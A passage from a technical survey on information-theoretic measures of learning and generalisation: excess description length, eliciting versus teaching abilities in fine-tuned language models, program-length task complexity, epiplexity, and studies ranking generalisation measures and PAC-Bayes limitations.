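| 2 | 0.6 | 150 | 100 | 125 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| Total | | 525 | 325 | 425 |

The excess is 325 bits and the finite surplus is 425 bits. They differ by 100 bits because the final model is still 0.1 bits per label worse than the best one. The finite surplus can never be smaller than the excess, because no model in the class has an expected loss below the best achievable.

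Using the test loss also prevents memorised labels from counting as learning. If the learner kept training on the same examples until it memorised them, and its test loss didn't change, its regret against the final model would rise to 525 bits while the excess stayed at 325 bits.

The excess depends on how the learner trains. A faster learner that reached 0.2 bits per label after the first block would have a code length of 400 bits and an excess of 200, even if it ended with the same model. The excess therefore measures how many extra bits this learner needed to encode the labels while it was learning, not how much information the final weights contain. Donoway and colleagues suggest looking for training algorithms that maximise the excess, but for a given final loss, that would favour slow learners.

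The excess is negative when the final model predicts new labels worse than the earlier models did on average. If further training made the learner overfit until its test loss was 0.6, the excess would be 525 − 600, or −75 bits. Donoway and colleagues prove that the expected excess can't be negative if no training step raises the expected risk. Even then, a single measurement can fall slightly below zero by chance.

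### Random labels, decisive examples and rare inputs

Donoway and colleagues use toy models to explain what the excess measures. If the labels are coin flips, each takes one bit to send, and the final model still needs one bit for each new label. The excess is therefore zero, however much the model is trained, unless it memorises the labels and becomes overconfident. Its test loss then rises above one bit per label, and the excess becomes negative.

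A single label can sometimes settle which rule is correct. Suppose that 1,024 rules are equally likely and only one of them predicts "yes" for a certain input. A Bayesian learner gives "yes" a probability of 1/1,024. If the label is "yes", it takes 10 bits to send and identifies the rule. But "yes" is rare, so on average this label provides only about 0.01 bits. A label's average information about the rule can't exceed the label's own entropy, which is at most one bit for a yes-or-no label, so Donoway and colleagues are wrong to write that it can be much larger.

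A few bits can still make a large difference to a model that already has the relevant ability. In the paper's example, "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all reasonable replies to "What is 2 + 2?", and one example is enough to show which kind of reply is correct. Choosing among three equally likely kinds takes about 1.6 bits, but the model can then reply correctly to every addition problem it already knew how to solve.

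Rules for rare inputs add little to the excess. If a rule applies to 1 per cent of inputs and saves one bit on each, learning it lowers the test loss by only 0.01 bits per example. The excess can therefore be small even when the model has improved a lot on a small part of the task.

### The same task from different starting points

Pretraining, the initial training of a model on a large, general dataset, in effect changes the prior. If a rule f determines every label, a Bayesian learner with prior P needs at most log₂(1/P(f)) bits to encode the labels, however many there are. If P(f) is 2^(−1,000), the limit is 1,000 bits. If pretraining has raised P(f) to 1/1,024, the limit is 10 bits. Both learners may start out guessing, so the difference may not show in their first predictions.

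Whitney and colleagues measured a similar effect by training small networks to recognise MNIST digits from different representations of the images. With a tolerance of 0.1 nats, the surplus was 1,837 nats for raw pixels but only 261 for features from a network pretrained on CIFAR-10. Features from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress the digits, had the shortest code with only 60 examples. With about 32,000 examples, they still had not reached the tolerance, and their surplus was already 1,705 nats. Code length on a small sample can therefore favour a representation that helps at first but limits the learner's eventual performance.

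Achille and colleagues turn this dependence into a distance between tasks. Roughly, the distance from task A to task B is the number of extra bits needed to describe a solution to B, given a solution to A. The distance is asymmetric. A model that can recognise both animals and tumours needs almost no new information to recognise animals alone, but one that only recognises animals may need a lot to recognise tumours. In their experiments, the distance correlated with how easily a pretrained network could be fine-tuned. They also note that gradient descent may fail to get from a solution of A to a solution of B even when the distance is small.

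### Eliciting an ability or teaching a new one

When fine-tuning improves a language model's performance, it may have taught the model something new or brought out an ability the model already had. Researchers call the first teaching and the second elicitation. *Bits That Count*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses the excess to tell them apart. The motive is partly safety. A model that has a dangerous ability but has not been given the right prompt poses a different risk from one that lacks the ability, though both may fail the same test before fine-tuning. Donoway and colleagues add that people with few resources might be able to bring out an existing ability.

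As the training set grows, the excess per label should change differently in the two cases. The table compares two imaginary learners that both start at one bit per label. The first must learn 100 equally common topics separately. It guesses on each topic until it has seen one example from it, then makes no more errors there. The second makes no errors after its first example from any topic.

| Training examples | Excess per label, 100 separate topics (bits) | Excess per label, one decisive example (bits) |
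|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.001 |

After 1,000 examples, the first learner has a total excess of about 100 bits and the second has 1 bit. The first learner's excess per label rises before it falls, while the second's only falls. Donoway and colleagues report the same contrast between teaching and elicitation in real language models. The first learner's rise ends at about 180 examples, so an experiment that began with 200 would show only the fall.

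The experiments in *Bits That Count* used Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. The paper reports that elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching did to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough for a model to reach a large fraction of its maximum performance.

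Two controls support this interpretation. When the researchers randomly permuted the labels, the excess fell almost to zero. When they first taught models a skill the task required, such as multiplication written with operators, the task showed the pattern of elicitation instead of teaching, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. This is strong evidence that the pattern depends on prior knowledge, because the task stayed the same.

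The excess also helped predict when LoRA, which trains only a small number of added parameters, would do worse than fine-tuning the whole model. Donoway and colleagues found that this happened above about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of excess per trained parameter for elicitation and above about 1 bit for teaching. For an adapter with 10,000 parameters, that is 100 to 1,000 bits for elicitation and about 10,000 bits for teaching. Donoway and colleagues have no theory that explains these values. Limited storage space alone seems unlikely to explain the lower threshold, since *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning can store 3.95 bits per parameter.

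Earlier work had measured elicitation by the number of parameters that training changes. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95 per cent of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits.

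### How short a program can adapt a model?

Another approach is to measure the length of a program that makes a pretrained model good at a task. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) uses this length to test the idea that language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining and that later training mainly makes it accessible. The paper defines a task's complexity at a given score as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score. The program can use the model's weights and standard Python libraries, which don't count towards its length.

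Nobody can compute this shortest length, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short programs of three kinds. The first gives the model a compressed prompt, the second contains compressed training examples and fine-tunes the model on them, and the third adds trained adapter weights. Prompts worked best in the shortest programs, training examples in medium-length ones and adapter weights in the longest.

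On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the accuracy of Olmo3-32B to 72.2 per cent. A program about 275 times as long raised it only to 78.4 per cent, and longer programs brought no substantial improvement. The number of bits needed therefore depends heavily on the target score.

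They also compared versions of the smaller Olmo3-7B from different stages of training. With random weights, its best accuracy on GSM8K was 1.1 per cent. The pretrained version reached 67.6 per cent, but this took a program of about 5 million bits. After post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference to the score. Post-training had therefore already supplied most of what the longer programs added to the pretrained version, perhaps partly because the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems.

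All these lengths are upper limits, because a shorter program may exist. Counting changed parameters can give a much higher limit than encoding the training data. Storing one bit per parameter of SmolLM3, another of the models, would take 3 billion bits, while encoding the whole mathematics training set took only about 30 million.

Program lengths and excess description lengths can't be compared directly. If a program contains training examples, its length counts both the questions and the answers, while excess description length counts only the answers and subtracts what the final model still can't predict. Program length also leaves out the work of finding the program. A 545-byte program may come from a long search through a large dataset, so a short program doesn't prove that an ability is easy to unlock.

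Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest applying the measure to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. If the shortest program for a dangerous task were about as long with the weights as without them, releasing the model would not make the task easier. However, they know of no good way to estimate how long that program would be without a pretrained model.

### Learnable structure under limited computation

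The earlier examples of parity and encryption showed that a short description can be useless to a learner with limited computing power. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, address part of this problem by limiting the running time of the programs that describe the data. Among all programs that can sample data and calculate probabilities within a time limit T, they choose the one that minimises

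length of the program + expected log loss on the data.

The length of the chosen program is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure visible within the time limit. The expected log loss is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random.

For example, a pseudorandom generator might expand a random 128-bit seed into a million bits. With unlimited time, we could describe the output by giving the seed and the generator. But if the generator is secure, no fast program can predict the output noticeably better than guessing. Finzi and colleagues prove that such data have nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

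This depends on the seed being random. If one secret key produced all the data, the chosen program could contain the key, and its 128 bits would count as structure even though no efficient learner could find them. The definition limits how long a program takes to run, but not how long it takes to find. In practice, researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks, so their estimates also depend on how hard the structure is to learn.

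The simplest estimate of how many bits a model absorbs is the area under its learning curve and above its final loss. In the example of 1,000 labels, this area is the excess of 325 bits. Finzi and colleagues vary the size of the network and the amount of training data to find the shortest total description for a given amount of computation. The area under the curve is a heuristic estimate and was typically several times larger than the length of a requential code, but both gave similar rankings of datasets.

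They tested the idea on cellular automata. Each automaton was a row of 64 cells, each on or off, and a fixed rule updated every cell from its own state and those of its two neighbours. Given the starting row, language models had to predict the row after 48 updates. There are 256 such rules, so 8 bits are enough to identify any of them, but the results were very different.

| Rule | Progress in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
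|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Quickly reached the best predictions | Low | Low |
| 30 | None | High | Low |
| 54 | Slow, continuing improvement | Medium | High |

A learner with unlimited computation could simulate all three rules exactly. For the models, which had limited computation, rule 15 left little to learn and rule 30 looked random. Rule 54 had patterns that the models could gradually learn and use, though they could not predict every cell.

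The order of the data also affects how much a model absorbs. When Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games, putting the final board position before the moves made the data harder to predict than putting it afterwards. It also raised the epiplexity, perhaps because the models had to work out how a game could have led to that position. The difference disappeared when little computation was available.

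High epiplexity means that a model has absorbed a lot of structure, but that structure may not be useful for another task. High entropy does not necessarily mean high epiplexity. Using requential codes, Qiu and colleagues found far more learnable structure in text than in images, even though the images had higher entropy.

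## Do these measures explain why neural networks generalise?

Researchers want a complexity measure to certify that a network has low risk, rank networks by their generalisation gaps, and explain why training finds functions that generalise. PAC-Bayes and description length can certify a network, but a test on held-out examples usually gives a tighter bound. Measures based on PAC-Bayes rank networks better than most other measures do, but not reliably. Both approaches only partly explain why networks generalise, because they show why a function with a short description generalises but not why training finds one.

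### Certifying one network

As in the first worked example, testing a network on 10,000 held-out examples gives a margin of 0.012 with 95 per cent confidence. If a developer uses the same examples to choose among 1,000 networks trained without them, the finite-class bound raises the margin only to 0.022.

A bound computed from training data lets the learner train on every example, but its complexity term usually loosens the bound more than the extra examples tighten it. With Hoeffding's inequality and δ = 0.05, the Occam bound adds a smaller margin to the measured error than a test on a held-out fifth of the data only if the function's description is shorter than about 17 bits, whatever the size of the dataset. Training on all the data may also produce a better function, which matters most when examples are scarce.

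The stronger argument for such bounds is scientific. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) describes a validation set as a measurement after the fact, which gives little insight into why a learner succeeded. A good bound would predict how learners behave in many conditions and help people design new learners.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) places a satisfactory theory between two extremes. Test error is precise, but it depends on every detail of the weights and the data, so it doesn't predict how the next network will perform. VC dimension depends on very few details, but it wrongly predicts how generalisation changes when a network becomes wider or deeper. A useful theory would give up some precision to depend on fewer details than test error does. We can test a proposed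 measure by changing how a network is built or trained and checking whether the measure changes with the gap between training and test error.

### Ranking networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues ran this test on more than 40 measures and over 10,000 image classifiers in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). Their main experiment, on CIFAR-10, used three values for each of seven settings, including depth, width, learning rate and dropout (randomly switching off units during training), which gave 2,187 combinations. They stopped training each network at the same low loss, because differences in the remaining loss would have helped to predict the gap.

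Jiang and colleagues scored each measure by Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the measure puts the networks in the same order as their generalisation gaps and −1 if it reverses the order. A measure could score well just by detecting a network's depth, which would have given 0.362 in this experiment. They therefore also calculated the correlation while changing one setting at a time and averaged the results, which lowered the score for detecting only depth to 0.11.

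| Measure | All networks | One setting at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Bound from the product of spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting point | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| VC dimension | −0.251 | −0.154 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Worst-case sharpness bound | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Worst-case sharpness, scaled to the size of each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |
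| The true gap plus random noise of about 2 points | 0.714 | 0.487 |

The PAC-Bayes measure compares the size of the weights with the amount of random noise that can be added to them before training error reaches 10 per cent. The sharpness measures replace random noise with the most harmful change of a given size. This makes the bound looser, but the sharpness measures ranked the networks better, so a tighter bound isn't necessarily a better guide to which network has the smaller gap between training and test error.

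Networks whose weights moved further from their starting point tended to have smaller generalisation gaps. This is the opposite of what a Gaussian PAC-Bayes bound with fixed noise would suggest, since a greater distance means a larger divergence in that bound. The PAC-Bayes measure's correlation with the gap was 0.71 when only the learning rate changed, but slightly negative for dropout and for width.

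Dziugaite and colleagues argued that averages hide such failures. They compared 24 measures on 1.6 million pairs of networks trained on CIFAR-10 or on photographs of house numbers. The networks in each pair differed in one setting, and each measure was used to predict which network had the larger generalisation gap. For every measure, they found at least one change of setting for which the prediction was always wrong.

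This standard is strict because one bad case is enough for a measure to fail. But when network depth varied, many measures failed in most cases. A PAC-Bayes measure of flatness did well when networks went from three layers to four, but failed completely from four to five. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data. The effect of width was hard to test because width barely changed the generalisation gap, and only 328 of 4,000 comparisons rose above the measurement noise.

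*In Search of Probeable Generalization Measures* (Jaegerman, Damouni and colleagues, 2021) is a later study with a narrower aim. It compared measures that can be applied to individual layers, which is useful for tuning a network, and released a collection of trained models for such tests. Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between prequential regret and the gap, which is higher than any in the table, but they used other networks and a different kind of correlation.

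Even if a measure correctly ranks networks by how well they generalise, the property it measures may not be what makes them generalise. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with the support vector machine, a linear classifier that uses the smallest weights giving every training example a margin of at least 1. One bound on its risk grows with the length of the weight vector and can be accurate. But doubling all the weights after training doubles the length without changing any prediction. The length after training reflects how well separated the data are, so it predicts the risk only if the weights are not changed afterwards.

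A valid bound also does not show that its complexity term matters. Viallard and colleagues put several of the measures from these comparisons into their disintegrated bound, along with one that a neural network had learned. The bound holds for all of them, whether or not they are related to generalisation.

### A simple task that defeats PAC-Bayes

Some theorists have asked whether information bounds could explain generalisation even in principle. In *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020), Livni and Moran studied thresholds on whole numbers, where the target labels a number positive if it exceeds some fixed value. A learner that returns any threshold consistent with the data needs fewer than 50 examples to get its risk below 25 per cent with 99 per cent confidence, however wide the range of numbers.

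PAC-Bayes provably can't establish this. For any learner, any number of examples and any limit on the divergence KL(Q‖P), there is a distribution for which, with probability at least 1/16 over the training set, either the risk exceeds 25 per cent or the divergence exceeds the limit. This is true even if the designer chooses the prior P knowing that distribution.

Suppose a learner puts its threshold at a training example, which could equally well have been any of k numbers. A single prior has to cover all k positions, so it can give most of them a probability of only about 1/k, and the divergence is about ln k. Rounding thresholds to a grid doesn't avoid this, because the distribution in the theorem can depend on the learner. All the examples could then fall between two grid points, where the rounded threshold predicts badly. For learners in general, the proof uses Ramsey theory, which shows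 that any large enough structure contains regular patterns, to pick out numbers on which the learner behaves regularly.

A designer who knows the distribution of inputs before choosing the learner can avoid this limitation. With ten thresholds at evenly spaced quantiles, at least one disagrees with any given target threshold on at most 5% of inputs, and a uniform prior over the ten limits the divergence to ln 10, or 2.3 nats.

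The NeurIPS meta-review of *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020) records an objection that the bound used in the paper was far from the tightest. Livni and Moran replied that Seeger's tighter bound can fail too. Their reply seems right, because the theorem shows that the divergence itself can be arbitrarily large.

The failure requires an enormous range of numbers. Livni and Moran show only that the number of examples must grow at least as fast as log* of the range, which is the number of times we must take logarithms to get down to 1. For the 2⁶⁴ values of a 64-bit number, log* is 5. Naming a threshold in this range takes 64 bits, so the Occam bound already guarantees a risk below 25 per cent with about 190 noiseless examples.

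Conditional mutual information avoids the problem even for an unlimited range. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues credit the idea to Steinke and Zakynthinou, who asked whether an observer could identify the training examples from the learned function. The observer sees n pairs of examples, and a coin toss decides which member of each pair goes into the training set. If the learner puts its threshold at the largest negative training example, the observer knows that the threshold must be at one of the 2n inputs, or nowhere if there were no negative examples, so it can contain at most log₂(2n + 1) bits of information about the tosses. For 10,000 training examples, that is 14.3 bits, or 9.9 nats. The usual bound on the expected gap is √(2I/n), where I is the information in nats, so the bound here is 0.045.

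Blum and Langford's PAC-MDL bound also handles thresholds easily, because it describes the labels of known inputs. The limitation therefore comes from fixing a prior over functions without seeing the inputs. Other information measures can avoid it. *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) extends the negative result to every class with infinite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on a learner that predicts labels one at a time. Neural networks with real-valued inputs can represent thresholds, so the result applies to them in principle, but it does not apply to networks run at a computer's finite precision.

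### Networks that are complicated only near their training data

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) made a more direct challenge in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. They wanted a bound that is small, applies to the network that ordinary training produces, and changes in the same way as the gap between training and test error when the network's size, the label noise or the amount of data varies. Several published bounds failed the last requirement.

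Nagarajan and Kolter trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits, one example at a time, until 99 per cent of the training examples had a large margin. According to their fitted trends, using 16 times as much data cuts test error by a factor of about 3.3 but raises the bounds they tested, including one that Neyshabur and colleagues had derived from PAC-Bayes, by a factor of at least 6.6. The bounds rose because the weights moved further from their starting point and the product of spectral norms grew. The problem was less severe when training used larger batches.

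Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that uniform convergence bounds can fail. These bounds limit the difference between risk and empirical risk for every function in a class at once, as the finite-class bound does. They can fail even when the class contains only the functions that the learner returns on typical training sets.

In the simplest example, a few coordinates of each input indicate its label and the many others contain only noise. A linear classifier is trained with one step of gradient descent. On a new example, the informative coordinates add 4 to the score for the correct label. If there are 1,000 times as many noise coordinates as training examples, the noise typically changes that score by only about 1, because it is unrelated to the noise in the training set. On a training example, the noise adds about 32, because the weights contain a copy of that noise.

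Reversing the noise in every training example changes the score to 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets all the reversed examples wrong. The reversed training set is as typical as the original, because reversed noise is equally likely. A uniform bound can exclude a fraction δ of training sets, but it must exclude the same ones for every function, and these can't include all the reversed sets. The bound must therefore be close to 1, although every function in the class has a risk close to zero. Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds are nearly vacuous here too.

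On the reversed set, empirical risk is much higher than risk, which is the opposite of overfitting. The proof works because existing techniques bound the difference in both directions, so it wouldn't rule out a truly one-sided bound. The result is also compatible with the classical theorem that learning every distribution requires uniform convergence because, as *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out, that theorem is about what is learnable in general, while the example is about one algorithm on one distribution.

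Nagarajan and Kolter found similar behaviour in an ordinary neural network. They trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Test error fell as they added training data. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all of them, even when it had been trained on about 60,000 points. They conjecture that training finds a boundary that is simple overall but has tiny fluctuations around the training examples.

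### Does a bound on a compressed copy explain the original?

Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that bounds for modified networks may succeed because compression and added noise remove these fluctuations. In the linear example, deleting the noise weights leaves a classifier with few parameters, a small test error and a useful bound. But they argue that this bound doesn't fully explain why the original classifier generalises, and show that no uniform convergence argument can extend it to the original in this case.

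Bazinet and colleagues' surrogate method needs only fresh, unlabelled inputs to measure how often the original classifier and a simpler surrogate disagree. If they almost always agreed, the method would certify the original. That would also suggest that the simple part generalises because its description is short, while the complicated part rarely affects new predictions. However, description length accounts only for the simple part, and we would have to measure how often the complicated part matters.

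The compressed copy loses more accuracy on harder tasks. On CIFAR10, Bazinet and colleagues' compressed network was about nine percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one. The short description can't explain the ordinary network's extra accuracy, because it describes only the compressed network.

### What the training set cannot reveal

A bound is uniformly tight if it is close to the risk for every learner and every distribution. Gastpar and colleagues proved that no bound that uses only the training set and the learned function is uniformly tight when the VC dimension of the function class is at least twice the number of examples.

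Suppose there are 1,000 photographs, a function class that can label them in every possible way, and a training set of 500. One learner returns a particular function whenever it fits the training set. If that function is the target, the risk is zero. Another learner picks at random among the functions that fit, so it typically mislabels half of the unseen photographs and has a risk of 25 per cent. The training set and returned function can be the same in both cases, so any risk estimate based on them must be wrong by at least 12.5 percentage points in one case. An error this large occurs for roughly half of all combinations of learner and distribution in the theorem.

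Knowing the learning algorithm helps only up to a point. Suppose a learner prefers parities that use only the first 50 of 100 bits, and it sees 50 random examples. If the target is one of these parities, the learner has a good chance of finding it. If the target also uses other bits, a preferred parity will still fit the data about 61 per cent of the time, and it will then be wrong on half of all new inputs. Nothing in the training set distinguishes the two situations. Gastpar and colleagues prove that for learners of this kind, any estimate of the risk will in some cases have at least a 14 per cent chance of being off by 25 percentage points. Neural networks can represent parities, and some specially designed ones provably learn them.

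Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that others may not see uniform tightness as important. A bound that limits a CIFAR10 network's error to 14 per cent is valid and useful however loose the method is elsewhere. But the theorem means that a high bound is weak evidence of a bad network. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a bound should state which distributions it suits or what it assumes about the learner. Choosing a PAC-Bayes prior is similar, because the bound is low only when functions near the prior fit the data.

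*Overfitting has a limitation* (Suzuki and Wang, 2025) takes the opposite approach, with a bound that depends only on the data distribution. It applies to any learner that ignores the order of its training examples, however large the model. The complexity term is Rényi entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread over the possible examples. Random labels raise the entropy, which would explain why they increase the gap. But the number of examples required for a useful bound grows exponentially with the entropy. Photographs almost never repeat exactly, so their entropy is high and the number required is far larger than any dataset. The bound therefore doesn't explain why networks do so well on real photographs.

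### Is a preference for short descriptions enough?

Wilson thinks soft inductive biases already answer the main puzzle. Classical theory obtains generalisation by restricting the class of functions. A soft inductive bias keeps a flexible class but favours some of the functions that fit the data over others. An Occam bound does this by giving most functions long descriptions, so it is vacuous for random labels but may be non-vacuous for real ones.

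Wilson also argues that other models share the behaviour people find most surprising in neural networks. Simple linear models show both benign overfitting and double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as models grow. Wilson still considers deep learning distinctive and mysterious in other respects.

This is a convincing account of how a model that can fit anything can still generalise. It doesn't explain why real tasks have short solutions in a code chosen beforehand, or why gradient descent finds them. Experiments give part of the answer. Mingard and colleagues' results for functions of seven bits are evidence that a preference for simple functions improves predictions of simple targets. For language models, Qiu and colleagues' codes of about one bit per parameter show that networks with short descriptions can perform almost as well as ordinary ones, but they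 don't show what leads training to such networks.

### When new data come from a different distribution

All these risk bounds, like a held-out test, assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the training data. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues give the example of medical records. People who live at high altitude have lower blood oxygen than people at sea level, so records from a mountain city follow a different distribution. A classifier trained at sea level to flag low oxygen might label many healthy people there as ill. Its description would be no longer, and its guarantee would still hold for patients at sea level.

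We can extend a guarantee if we know how much the distribution has changed. Suppose the risk is 2 per cent and a tenth of new patients come from a population on which the classifier may always be wrong. The risk is then at most 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 100, or 11.8 per cent. Or, if no kind of patient becomes more than five times as common, the risk can grow at most fivefold, to 10 per cent. We can't learn either fact from the training data alone, and the second method fails for kinds of patient that were absent from the original distribution.

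A short description does not by itself keep a function accurate when the distribution of inputs changes. In the earlier example, the target follows a simple rule except on a thousand rare inputs, so the simple rule has a low risk and a good bound. If those exceptions come to make up most of the inputs, the rule will be wrong most of the time. A longer function that lists the exceptions would do better, even though its original bound was worse.

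The direct remedy is to collect labelled examples from the new distribution. If the network is tested on 200 of them, its risk is at most 0.087 above the measured error, again with 95 per cent confidence. If the network needs further training on the new distribution, the bounds for fine-tuning apply.
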